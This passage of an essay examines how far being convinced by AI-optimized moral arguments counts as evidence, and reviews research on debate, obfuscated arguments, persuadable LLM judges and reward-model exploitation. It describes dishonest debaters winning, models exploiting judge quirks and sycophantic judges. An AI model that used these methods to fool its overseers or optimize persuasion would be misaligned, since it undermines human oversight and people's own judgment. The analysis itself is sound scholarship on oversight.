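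Dai has also pointed out that persuaders don't threaten everyone equally. A man who is certain that only obedience to one text matters can tell his AI system to block every outside message about morality. He doesn't think he loses anything by this, because he believes he has nothing to learn. The donor, who is unsure how much she owes to strangers, can't do the same without giving up arguments that might help her decide. She therefore remains exposed to persuaders, including the certain man, who can still send her messages.

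Small effects could add up under these conditions. Suppose that 20 people in a community of 100 are certain of some simple value and block all messages, and that each year their persuaders convert 5% of the others, who then block all messages too. After ten years, 52 of the 100 would be certain, and after twenty years 71 would be, even if there were no good reasons for the value. This calculation assumes that nobody ever goes back. The follow-up results suggest that most people would if they kept hearing other views, but converts who block messages would stop hearing those views and so be less likely to go back.

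No experiment described here tests whether uncertain people move more, and Lyu and colleagues leave differences between individuals to later work. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems had a larger lead over human persuaders with people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4) and with people who initially agreed less with the proposal (8.7 against 3.7). The second difference is partly because people who already agree have less room to move. Among people who had initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of humans. But knowing little about an issue and opposing a proposal are not the same as moral uncertainty, and a firm opponent may be open to argument. Dai's certain man protects himself by never starting the conversation, and the experiments can't show this effect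 because the researchers paid everyone to listen.

### What holds persuaders back

Persuading people is harder outside the experiments, which remove most of the usual obstacles. Participants volunteered, received about £12 an hour and gave a stranger their attention for a quarter of an hour, whereas most people ignore most messages from strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach can matter more than skill. Access to messaging platforms also limits what an AI persuader can do. People may come to dismiss arguments they know a machine wrote, although labelling messages as AI-written has not made them less persuasive so far. These obstacles matter less when people start the conversation themselves, as hundreds of millions do with chatbots every week. Nobody yet knows whether the effects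 of repeated conversations would add up or would each fade as the effect of a single conversation does.

Moral argument has its own obstacle, because people often accept a conclusion without acting on it. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for Forethought under a pen name, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) observes that people who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give most of their money away, rarely change their behaviour. If so, the donor may agree with a persuader and still not give a tenth of her income.

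Bentham's Bulldog finds this worrying rather than comforting. Nearly every past society accepted practices that later generations thought monstrous, and ours is unlikely to be the first without such mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog therefore argues that AI systems should take moral arguments seriously and sometimes change their priorities because of them. The post also argues that people should eventually let such systems make most important decisions, provided the systems first prove trustworthy in less important ones, are good at philosophy and change their values only for good reasons.

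The argument is strong against protecting people or AI systems from persuasion by keeping their values fixed. Bentham's Bulldog compares fixing today's values to the ancient Egyptians forcing every later society to share theirs. But an AI system that changes its priorities in response to arguments is itself a judge, and somebody could search for the arguments that move it most. Requiring it to change only for good reasons assumes that it can recognise them, and optimized arguments would test that ability. One way to measure the ability, suggested in the post, is to ask professional philosophers whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. That works if the philosophers judge quality alone, but if they don't, Dickens's warning about training on philosophers' ratings applies. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that ethics is harder to verify than many other subjects, but thinks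 the problem is far from hopeless and leaves the solution to a later piece.

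## How much being persuaded should count as evidence

If optimization makes conviction a weaker sign of truth, the donor who has just read the charity's letter needs to know how much weaker. She can answer this with the likelihood ratio, which Hahn and Oaksford used to measure the strength of arguments. Her evidence is that the letter convinced her, so the ratio is the probability that such a letter would convince her if she had a duty to give, divided by the probability that it would convince her if she didn't.

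Suppose she starts 30% confident that well-off people have this duty. A friend who argues in the ordinary way convinces her 60% of the time when he is right and 20% of the time when he is wrong. In 1,000 such conversations, he would be right in 300 and convince her in 180 of those. He would be wrong in 700 and convince her in 140 of those. He is right in 180 of the 320 conversations that convince her, so being convinced should raise her confidence to about 56%.

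An optimized persuader convinces her 80% of the time when it is right and 70% when it is wrong. She ends up convinced in 240 cases where it is right and 490 where it is wrong, so her confidence should rise only from 30% to about 33%. She may feel just as sure as she did after talking with her friend, but that feeling is now almost no evidence that the persuader is right.

| Persuader | Convinces her when right | Convinces her when wrong | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after being convinced |
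|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary friend | 60% | 20% | 3 | 56% |
| Clumsy friend | 6% | 2% | 3 | 56% |
| Skilled teacher | 90% | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| Optimized persuader | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 33% |

The teacher is far more persuasive than the clumsy friend, but being convinced by either is equally strong evidence. Skill doesn't weaken the evidence if it raises the persuader's chance of success in the same proportion whether he is right or wrong. It does weaken the evidence when he often convinces people of wrong conclusions. If he would convince her every time when right and 70% of the time when wrong, being convinced should raise her confidence only from 30% to 38%.

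Nobody has measured these rates for a moral persuader. The first conspiracy-theory experiment by Costello and colleagues gives a rough idea. Shifts of 40 points or more were about 2.3 times as common after arguments against the mostly false theories as after arguments for them. A likelihood ratio of 2.3 would raise someone's confidence from 30% to almost 50%. But the average shifts in the two directions were almost equal, so the ratio depends on how large a shift counts as being convinced.

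The donor may also not know whether the letter was optimized. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that her friend wrote it himself or that he forwarded an optimized one. If it convinces her, her confidence should be 40%, which is lower than the midpoint between 56% and 33% (about 45%). An optimized letter convinces her in 73% of cases and her friend's own letter in 32%, so being convinced is itself a reason to suspect that the letter was optimized.

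### Checking the reasons instead

These calculations use only the fact that the letter convinced her. The reasons in it are separate evidence, and how much she can rely on them depends on how well she can assess them. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl discusses this difference using a case from David Christensen. A woman solves a logic puzzle and then learns that she has taken a drug that ruins most people's ability to solve such puzzles. The drug hasn't affected her, and the facts of the puzzle still entail her answer. Christensen thinks she should lose confidence anyway, because she can't tell that she is one of the few people it doesn't affect. Others object that this gives too little weight to her correct reasoning.

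Fantl thinks that someone who cannot reliably evaluate an argument should set its reasons aside and count only the fact that it seemed flawless as evidence. Someone who can verify a step doesn't need to do this, and the speaker's motive doesn't matter for that step. Listeners can verify more of an argument in some subjects than in others.

A proof is the easiest case, because the listener can check it herself. Suppose a swindler bets that among any 367 people, two have the same birthday, and explains that there are only 366 possible dates. He wants the listener's money, but anyone can see that he is right. But checking can go wrong, as with a trick proof that 1 = 0. Start with two equal nonzero numbers, a = b, and derive (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b). Cancelling (a − b) from both sides leaves a + b = b, so 2b = b and 2 = 1, and subtracting 1 gives 1 = 0. Someone who doesn't notice that a − b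 is zero, and so can't be cancelled, may think she has verified every step, but she should still be more confident that 1 and 0 are different than that she checked the proof correctly.

Once the donor has confirmed a factual claim, such as the letter's figure for malaria, it doesn't matter who made it. Omissions are still a problem, because the writer's motive affects which facts are missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes an auditor who expects a biased list of facts and ignores it when it arrives, even though he needn't think any item is false.

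A moral thought experiment is harder still to assess. Suppose the letter uses the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom a passer-by could save with no harm beyond muddy clothes. The donor judges that it would be wrong to walk on. That judgment is hers whatever the charity's motive, but the charity may have chosen the details that produce it, such as giving the child her daughter's name. She can test the judgment by changing the name, adding ten other adults beside the pond, or imagining that a different child falls in every day for the rest of her life.

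If her judgment survives changes that she chose, it depends less on the charity's selection. But the letter also needs the premise that no morally important difference separates the child in the pond from a stranger abroad. As with the claim that a list of facts is complete, she can only test this premise by looking for something missing and failing to find it. She should therefore discount her sense that the premise is obviously true more than any other part of her conviction.

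### Rejecting an argument without refuting it

Philosophers associate Socrates with the old ideal of following the argument where it leads, which is also the title of a 2011 paper by Thomas Kelly of Princeton University. In an earlier paper, which Fantl quotes, Kelly explained why someone who can't find a flaw in an argument may still be right to reject its conclusion. Either the argument has no flaw or she has missed one, and she should keep her view if the second explanation is better. Kelly calls this an unusually modest form of dogmatism, because it rests on her awareness of her own limits.

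Fantl turns this into a calculation. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" when someone has spent significant time on it, finds each step compelling and can't expose a flaw. Zeno's ancient arguments that nothing moves are like this for many people, who nevertheless know that things move. Let M mean that the argument is misleading and AF that it is apparently flawless. Then

P(M | AF) = P(AF | M) · P(M) / P(AF).

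Suppose a man is 95% sure that an argument against his view is misleading. If only 10% of misleading arguments of this kind would seem flawless to him, compared with 60% of sound ones, finding no flaw should reduce his confidence to 76%. If those two rates are instead 70% and 80%, as for the optimized persuader, his confidence should fall only to about 94%.

According to Fantl, the two rates are close when an argument relies on kinds of evidence or methods that the listener hasn't learned to evaluate. He says he wouldn't be surprised to find no flaw in a statistical argument for psychic phenomena even if it were misleading, because he is an amateur at such statistics. Experts would expect to spot a mistake, so they should be more troubled when they can't. Ballantyne's *Let Me Think About It More* (2024) questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to keep one's knowledge in this way.

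Fantl also considers how much evidence the mere existence of a counterargument provides. A surgeon tells an injured worker that she has broken a bone in her wrist. Later, in the office of her employer's doctor, she sees her X-ray with a note on it that no fracture is visible. She can't read X-rays, but she should still lose confidence in the surgeon's diagnosis, because an X-ray like that would be surprising if the bone were broken. On controversial questions, people should expect convincing arguments against the truth, so finding one is less informative. Searching through a thousand drafts makes a convincing argument less informative even on moral questions that nobody has yet disputed, since the search may find a convincing letter for a conclusion that no human writer would have defended.

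Fantl's result protects people who already know that a conclusion is false, so it helps the donor less than it may seem to, since she is only 70% confident that she has no duty to give. She also isn't an amateur at moral judgment in the way that he is at statistics. But anyone is at a disadvantage against a letter that has already survived a test against a copy of their own objections. This gives her a reason to stay near 30% confident that she has a duty to give, but not to be sure that the letter is wrong.

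The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion from experience in Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history, and found him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other unorthodox historians, who were almost as convincing and contradicted one another. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should accept the professors' view. If false arguments in a field sound just as convincing as true ones, he reasoned, their convincingness is no evidence (in the terms used here, the likelihood ratio is 1), and he should keep the beliefs he started with.

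By reading rival cranks, Alexander in effect measured how often wrong arguments of this kind convinced him. The donor could do the same by asking the charity's model for its best letter against the duty to give, and another for a duty to give only to her neighbours. If she finds all three letters equally convincing, she learns that her conviction doesn't distinguish between them. If only one still convinces her after a day's thought, her conviction is better evidence than she feared. Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but he thinks most people shouldn't trust theirs, because anyone who argues well could talk them into anything.

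A more extreme policy is to avoid the letter altogether. Saul Kripke raised a paradox about this in a 1972 lecture. Someone who knows that a claim is true also knows that any evidence against it is misleading, and misleading evidence deserves no attention. It seems to follow that he may ignore all later evidence against the claim.

Gilbert Harman, who reported the paradox, answered that new evidence can destroy the knowledge that was supposed to justify ignoring it. Someone who knows that his car is in the car park may stop knowing it when a reliable colleague reports seeing a car just like it towed away. Kripke replied that Harman's answer doesn't apply to a dogmatist who acts quickly enough to avoid the evidence. The man Dai describes, who is certain of his views, does this by telling his AI system to block messages about morality.

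The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good against such avoidance. Good showed that when evidence costs nothing, gathering it is the best policy for someone who wants to make good decisions. But the theorem assumes that she will use the evidence correctly, and this is what an optimized persuader makes difficult. Suppose the donor will give only if her confidence in the duty exceeds 50%, and count it as a mistake if she gives without a duty or has the duty and doesn't give. These are her chances of a mistake:

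| What she does | Chance of a mistake |
|---|---|
| Ignores everyone | 30% |
| Listens to the ordinary friend and updates correctly | 26% |
| Reads the optimized letter and updates correctly | 30% |
| Reads the optimized letter and trusts it like the friend | 55% |

In the last case, she gives whenever the letter convinces her, including the 49% of occasions when it convinces her wrongly. Throwing the letter away is better than reading it and acting on her conviction, but discounting that conviction is just as safe and still lets her check the letter's facts.

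### What the discount would have cost reformers

Discounting persuasive moral arguments makes people more likely to keep the beliefs they already have, including their worst mistakes. Suppose a planter in Virginia in 1800 is 5% confident that slavery is a grave wrong. Over several years, four independent speakers each persuade him that it is. If being persuaded by each speaker has a likelihood ratio of 3, his confidence should rise to 81%. If he discounts each speaker as he would an optimized letter, it rises to only 8%, and his caution harms the people he enslaves.

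Alexander accepts a version of this drawback. He writes that people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or cranks, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. Philosophers face a similar problem with arguments in the style of G. E. Moore, who held that ordinary convictions can be more certain than the premises of any argument against them. In *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, McPherson considers how well such arguments work against revisionary views of morality, which he takes to include theories that attack common-sense morality. Abolitionists also attacked what a planter's neighbours regarded as common sense, so the same kind of argument could have been used against them.

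Common sense also can't be right about everything. Frances's *Philosophical Proofs Against Common Sense* lists claims that each seem undeniable. The first is that no one with less than one cent is rich. The second is that if no one with less than one cent is rich, then no one with less than two cents is. The list continues cent by cent to a trillion dollars, and the last claim is that some people with less than a trillion dollars are rich. These claims can't all be true, so rejecting every argument against common sense would mean rejecting some successful ones.

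Resistance to persuasion has sometimes protected people from moral error too. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that let the state sterilize people against their will. A law student who had researched the history of eugenics commented under Alexander's essay that nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments. Pierce Butler, the only justice who dissented, gave no reasons. These cases don't show whether distrust of moral arguments has prevented more harm than it has caused, and nobody seems to have a good way to measure this.

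A better rule would discount arguments based on how they were selected, regardless of how uncomfortable their conclusions are. Fantl considers discounting arguments by their content, such as when earlier arguments for racist conclusions turned out to be misleading. He hopes some version of this can work, but recognizes that people he disagrees with can use it too. For example, opponents of abortion point out that defenders of slavery also denied that some humans counted fully as human. He also leans towards discounting arguments from people with a selfish motive in some cases, though he admits he has no decisive argument for doing so.

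How a letter was selected is a separate matter from what it says and why it was sent. A sincere charity can test a thousand drafts and send the most persuasive one, and so can a campaigner for slavery. How much being persuaded by the letter counts as evidence depends on how many versions the persuader tried, whose reactions decided between them, and whether the same process would have found an equally convincing letter for the opposite view.

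By this standard, the abolitionists' arguments lose little weight as evidence. The abolitionists chose effective material, such as a diagram from the late 1780s that showed captives packed into the slave ship *Brookes*, but they based the diagram on measurements of a real ship, published it to everyone, and faced replies from rich opponents. They couldn't test a thousand diagrams on a model of one planter's mind. The planter's 5% wasn't a neutral starting point, because his view came from people who profited from slavery and from preachers who depended on them. If he discounts new arguments because of how they were selected, he should discount his old convictions in the same way.

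The rule is still open to abuse, because a reader rarely sees how an argument was selected and can always claim that an unwelcome one was selected for its persuasiveness. In 1835, opponents of abolitionist mail called it incendiary, a mob in Charleston burned sacks of it, and the US Postmaster General let southern postmasters refuse to deliver it. A charge of manipulation should therefore rest on evidence about how someone produced the argument, such as records of the drafts. The reader, or an AI filter acting for her, has to collect that evidence.

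A future reformer may also be right and use an optimized letter. The donor would then discount a sound argument. To avoid dismissing it entirely, she can write its central reason in her own words, leave out the hospital ward, and reconsider it a month later. A good reason should remain more persuasive after this than a phrase chosen to move her. The charity still chose which reason to give her, so some of the selection remains.

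Lower confidence doesn't always justify inaction either. A planter who thinks there is a 30% chance that he is committing a terrible wrong has a strong reason to stop, since the wrong would be far worse than his loss of income. A persuader can exploit this reasoning by claiming that the stakes are enormous. Alexander notes that the smartest people he knows ignore some arguments of that form, although none has given him a coherent refutation. The planter's case is different because the harm to the people he enslaves is certain, and he doubts only whether he may inflict it.

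### Whether the argument undermines itself

Suppose the numbered argument convinces the donor that being convinced by optimized moral arguments is weak evidence. It seems she should then distrust her conviction that this argument is right. But if she rejects the argument for that reason, she loses her reason for distrusting it.

She can accept this argument with moderate confidence without contradicting herself, because it makes conviction weaker evidence, and only to the extent that someone optimized the case she read. But she should hold it to the same standard as the letter. She can redo the calculation that produced 33% and ask whether the experiments on fabrication used realistic judges. She has more reason to be cautious about premise 4, that little independent evidence exposes moral mistakes, because it too is a claim that nothing is missing.

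Even if someone did optimize the case for the argument, her conviction may count for more than it does with the letter. Suppose that if the argument is right, an optimized persuader convinces her of 80% of true claims and 70% of false ones, and if it is wrong, the persuader convinces her of 80% of true claims but only 27% of false ones. The argument is itself a true claim in the first case and a false one in the second, so her chance of being convinced by it was 80% if it is right and 27% if it is wrong. The ratio is about 3, so her confidence should rise from 30% to 56%.

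The result holds only if there is no third possibility. A cynic might think that persuasion has nothing to do with good reasons. He also rejects the argument, since he denies premise 1, but if he is right, she could easily be convinced of something false. If she takes the cynic seriously, her conviction supports the argument less. The argument's support then comes mostly from what she has been able to check, including the evidence that good reasons ordinarily do persuade.

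## Whether opposing advocates, better judges or filters restore the link

The donor can protect herself by discounting her own conviction, but she then discounts good arguments along with bad ones, and she seldom knows how much to discount. Another approach is to change how she encounters the letter so that her conviction becomes good evidence again. Researchers have suggested adding an opponent who argues the other side, using a judge that is harder to fool, or having an AI system inspect the letter before she reads it.

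### Opposing advocates

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having them debate. Two copies of a model give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements about them. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Irving and colleagues conjectured that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

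Suppose a debater's main claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of those on ten more, and so on through six levels. The bottom level then has a million claims, far too many for the judge to check. But an opponent who disputes the main claim has to say which of the ten claims below it is wrong, then which of the ten below that one, and so on. After six such choices, the judge has only one claim to check. If the opponent knows where the mistake is, he can lead the judge to it, so a debater who expects a competent opponent gains nothing by lying. Irving and colleagues also proved that, in an idealized version with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle a far larger class of questions than he could by checking one side's proof alone.

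In a small experiment, two programs debated which digit a handwritten image showed, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six of the image's pixels. The judge named the right digit 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 89% of the time when the debaters chose them.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models read a long story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judges saw only the models' arguments and the passages they quoted. Language models acting as judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and people 88% of the time, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who had no help. The judges also became more accurate when the researchers optimized the debaters to be more persuasive, which is the opposite of what premise 3 predicts for a lone persuader. The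 quotations probably matter here, because the judges could see which ones really appeared in the story, and the debater with the right answer had better passages to quote.

In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They compared it with a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and debate gave better results on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't. Results were mixed on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem.

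The donor's situation is more like the second group of tasks. She can already see most of what is relevant to the duty to give, and her difficulty is deciding how much it matters.

In the 2025 paper *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many already had strong opinions. People who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides were about 4 to 10% more accurate than people who talked with one adviser. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs judging claims about COVID-19, but only 4.7% for sceptics. Debate therefore helped people judge more accurately even on divisive subjects, though it helped least where the judge's starting view was the main obstacle.

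These results depend on having a competent advocate on the side of the truth. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, showed what can happen without one. They used questions about common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer (they can). One model explained the right answer neutrally, with instructions not to use persuasive techniques. Another defended a false answer forcefully and admitted no doubt. A third, from the same family, chose between them without hearing any rebuttal. The researchers weighted each mistake by how sure the judge was:

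weighted error rate = (total confidence in wrong verdicts) / (total confidence in all verdicts).

Suppose a judge gives two right verdicts with confidence 0.9 and 0.7 and two wrong ones with confidence 0.8 and 0.2. Half of its verdicts are wrong, but its confidence-weighted error rate is 1.0/2.6, or 38%, because its confidence in one of the wrong verdicts was only 0.2.

All five models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, sometimes chose the falsehood, often with high confidence. Most made the fewest confident mistakes when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. Shorter answers may have contained too little information to expose the falsehood, and longer ones may have contained more rhetoric. Most of the models also did worse on ordinary questions than on trick questions. The contest was unequal by design, so it is weak evidence against debate between equals. But it resembles the common situation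 in which a careful writer and a skilled campaigner publish on the same question and never answer each other.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate also assumes that the honest debater can find the mistake. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described cases where the debater can't, a problem they called *obfuscated arguments*.

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a 600-digit number is prime. It is the product of two large primes, and the honest debater has run a quick mathematical test showing that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't find the factors. The judge can't follow the test and accepts only division. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the possible divisors into a lower and an upper range, and says that neither contains one. The honest debater knows this is false but has to guess which range to dispute, and guess again each time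 the dishonest debater splits the chosen range. At least one guess will almost certainly be wrong. The judge then divides by the one number left, finds a remainder, and sides with the dishonest debater, who didn't need to know the factors to win.

Moral arguments can have the same structure. In Frances's list of claims about wealth, the amount rises by one cent with each claim. Everybody can see that something has gone wrong by the end, but nobody can identify the faulty step. A persuader could lead the donor through forty cases, each slightly different from the last, to a conclusion she would have rejected at the start. An opponent who could say only that the conclusion is absurd would seem to have no answer.

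An opposing advocate could object that each step of a long argument has a small chance of being wrong and that these chances add up. But the same objection applies to a long argument that is right, so the judge still can't tell a sound argument from a flawed one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks the main claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how probable each one is. The prover must then choose one of these estimates and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, the estimator can say that each range is 50% likely to be free of divisors. The prover doesn't know which range contains one, so he can't show that either estimate is wrong.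 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that under certain conditions an honest debater can win without much more computing power than his opponent.

The most important condition is stability: small errors in the estimates must not change the answer much. An argument with 100 necessary and independent steps fails this condition. If each step is 99% likely to be true, the conclusion is 37% likely, but if each is 99.9% likely, it is 90% likely. The debaters would have to settle differences of less than one percentage point, which they cannot do for moral premises. Ten separate reasons for giving, each of which still has some weight if the others fail, would come much closer to meeting the condition. A judge could therefore refuse to be persuaded by long chains of moral reasoning unless the persuader can break them into independent reasons, though this would also exclude some good arguments.

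### What carries over to moral questions

An opponent could show the donor many of the faults she has trouble finding alone. He could point out that the letter uses "harm" in two senses, that its malaria figure is too high, or that it leaves out the other people who could help. He could also ask her to imagine that a child falls into the pond every day.

A debater can't end a moral dispute by quoting a passage. When debaters break a factual claim into parts, they eventually reach something the judge can look up. If the claim is that people have a duty to give, the debaters instead reach claims such as "distance makes no moral difference", which the judge can only check against her own reaction, and both debaters have learned to influence that reaction.

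Matching debaters for skill also cancels only the advantage that comes from skill, so the listener's own leanings can still decide the debate. Suppose the reasons for the duty to give are worth 10 points more than the reasons against it, and each debater's technique adds 30 points. The donor would rather keep her money, which adds 15 points to any case against giving. The case against then wins by 5 points, despite having worse reasons and no better advocate. Such leanings seem to have decided many of the moral debates that Carro and colleagues ran.

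Equal skill is also hard to guarantee outside an experiment. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, worries that persuasive AI will let a few powerful actors dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the arguments people draw on when discussing moral and political issues. The charity can pay for a thousand drafts, while its opponents may have no advocate at all. Debate would then need a rule that gives both sides equal resources, and someone with the power to enforce it. Researchers could also limit AI persuaders to human length and speed, which removed their lead in the policy experiments, but this wouldn't give the charity's opponents an advocate.

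### Better judges

A good judge has to discount differences in the advocates' skill. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how well language models do this on questions without an agreed answer. They took 15 appeal cases in which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of different ability wrote 1,200 short arguments for the two sides. Language models in 20 set-ups then read the facts and one argument from each side, by different advocates, and decided who should win.

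Their measure of persuadability for a pair of advocates is

p = |m₁ − m₂| / (2n),

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won and n is the number of trials. Chance decided which side each advocate took, so a judge that went only by the facts and the law should give both about half the wins, and p would be near 0. If one advocate won every time, p would be 0.5.

All 20 judges were persuadable. On average, the more successful advocate in a pair won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and 90% of the time. The table shows this second win rate for six of the judges, and the results of two other tests. In one, the researchers swapped the order of the two sides. In the other, the judge reached a verdict without hearing any arguments, and the researchers then gave it only an argument against that verdict.

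| Judge | Wins for the stronger advocate in the most unequal pair | Verdicts that changed when the sides swapped places | Verdicts that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (more reasoning) | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (no reasoning) | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 35% | 75% |
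| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The stronger advocate had the smallest advantage when GPT-5-nano was the judge (first column), but this seems to be because the model couldn't tell which advocate was better. Its verdict changed in 58% of trials when the sides swapped places, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The evidence that larger models are less persuadable is therefore mixed when two advocates compete. It is clearer for one-sided arguments, where the largest commercial models rarely changed their verdicts and most of the others usually did.

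Even this firmness can depend on how an argument is presented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% of its verdicts when it read an opposing argument afresh, but 55% when it saw the argument as a user's reply to its own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy. A debate between two advocates has no single user to please, which is a modest point in its favour.

A judge must be open to changing its mind to give a fair hearing, and the stronger advocate may have won by finding better legal points. To test whether legal content mattered, the researchers had an advocate argue against a copy of itself that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, though only one of the differences was statistically significant on its own. Legal content therefore made some difference, but nobody knows how much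 of the persuasion it explains.

People didn't provide a clear standard either. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed in only 100 cases on which argument was more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the judge models did. But the models also consistently rated GPT-4o's lowest, which neither graduate did, so the models apparently shared a preference that the graduates didn't.

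Reinforcement learning against one fixed judge strengthens whatever raises that judge's score, whether it is a good reason or something that appeals to a quirk of the judge. As a model learns to avoid obvious mistakes, its outputs differ less in quality, so the quirks account for more of the remaining differences in score, and the model has thousands of rounds to find them. It overfits to the judge, as a student who has learned one examiner's tastes may do worse with another.

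Using several judges helps to the extent that their mistakes differ. Suppose judge j gives an argument the score

Sⱼ = Q + C + Iⱼ,

where Q is quality, C is an error that all the judges share, and Iⱼ is an error peculiar to judge j. Averaging k judges leaves Q and C as they were and divides the variance of the peculiar errors by k. If Q, C and I have variances of 1, 0.5 and 1.5 and follow independent bell curves, then quality accounts for a third of a high score from a single judge, and for 61% of a high average from ten judges. Adding more judges can never raise this above 67%, because the shared error remains. Changing the judge from round to round works in much the same way. Training stops reinforcing tricks that work on only one judge, but still reinforces the tricks that work on all of them.

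Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that combining several reward models in ordinary chatbot training reduced but didn't eliminate the exploitation of their errors, because the models tended to make similar ones. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' chatbot learned a trick that also fooled a judge it had never trained against.

A stronger version of changing judges is to correct the judge with new human ratings of the model's latest arguments. That works when the raters can see what has gone wrong. On a moral question, though, the raters are people like the donor, so each new group would give high ratings to an argument that exploits a weakness most people share.

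### Warning the reader

The donor might instead have an AI assistant that reads her letters before she does. Wei Dai and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued about such assistants in an online discussion. Dai imagined an assistant that receives a novel moral argument from its user's friend and can't tell whether a hostile AI system is using the friend to manipulate the user. Shah first answered that the assistant should explain the risk and let the user decide.

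Dai replied that this works only if the assistant can distinguish correct or well-intentioned philosophy from "philosophy optimized for persuasion". If it can't, incautious people will read such messages and their views will be compromised, while cautious people will throw the messages away and be cut off from everyone else's moral thinking.

Shah suggested two things the assistant could do without knowing how the letter was written. It could notice that the letter was one-sided and offer the missing counterarguments. Or it could tell the user that she might have received a different letter that would have convinced her of the opposite, and ask whether she still wanted to read this one.

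Dai objected that bad counterarguments persuade people too. The assistant could therefore find a persuasive counterargument to almost anything, so its warning would always be the same. Reading the counterarguments would also be dangerous, because the assistant would have chosen them for their persuasiveness. Friends might also stop sending each other arguments, for fear that the recipient's assistant would talk the recipient into the opposite view.

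The danger of reading counterarguments affects only one of Shah's suggestions, because the assistant can report that an equally convincing opposite letter exists without showing it to her. Dai's point that the warning would always be the same affects both, and its force depends on how often the assistant would fail to find an opposite letter. Suppose it finds one for 95% of letters with false conclusions and 85% of letters with true ones. The optimized letter from the previous section raised the donor's confidence from 30% to 33%. If the assistant then finds an opposite letter, her confidence should return to about 30%, so the warning gives her almost no information. If it searches hard and finds none, her confidence should rise to about 60%, provided that its success depends only on whether the conclusion is true. With these figures, that would happen for only about one convincing letter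 in twelve.

To run this search, the assistant must predict what would convince the donor, so it needs the same kind of simulated reader the charity used. It could then manipulate her itself, and she would have to trust whoever controls it.

Shah accepted that the user would be in trouble if the letter persuaded even the assistant and the assistant knew of no counterarguments, but he saw no reason to expect this. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI persuasion at very roughly 1 in 1,000, about a hundredth of the risk from AI systems that don't try to do what their users want, though he called his numbers very fake. Dai thought the risk from such systems was between one and five times as large as the risk from persuasion. Most of the disagreement is about whether assistants will be good at philosophy by the time persuaders are.

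### Whether an equal can spot manipulation

Paul Christiano gave a reason for optimism in a separate exchange with Dai, arguing that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as creating one. If the charity picked its letter by predicting the donor's reaction, an equally capable assistant can make the same prediction.

He supported this with an argument from probability. Let X be the verdict the donor would reach after ideal deliberation, X′ the verdict she reaches after the letter, and X″ her assistant's best guess at X once it has seen both the letter and X′. If the assistant knows everything the charity knows, the charity can't expect to push X″ in a direction it chooses. With the earlier figures, the letter convinces her 73% of the time, and the assistant's estimate then rises to 33%. The other 27% of the time, the estimate falls to 22%. The average is still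 30%, where it started. The assistant has allowed for the charity's skill and knows that the letter has made the donor's own verdict less informative.

Christiano listed several complications. Nobody has defined ideal deliberation, and people may only be able to do it together. Other people's opinions are also evidence about X, and the charity may know things about them that the assistant doesn't.

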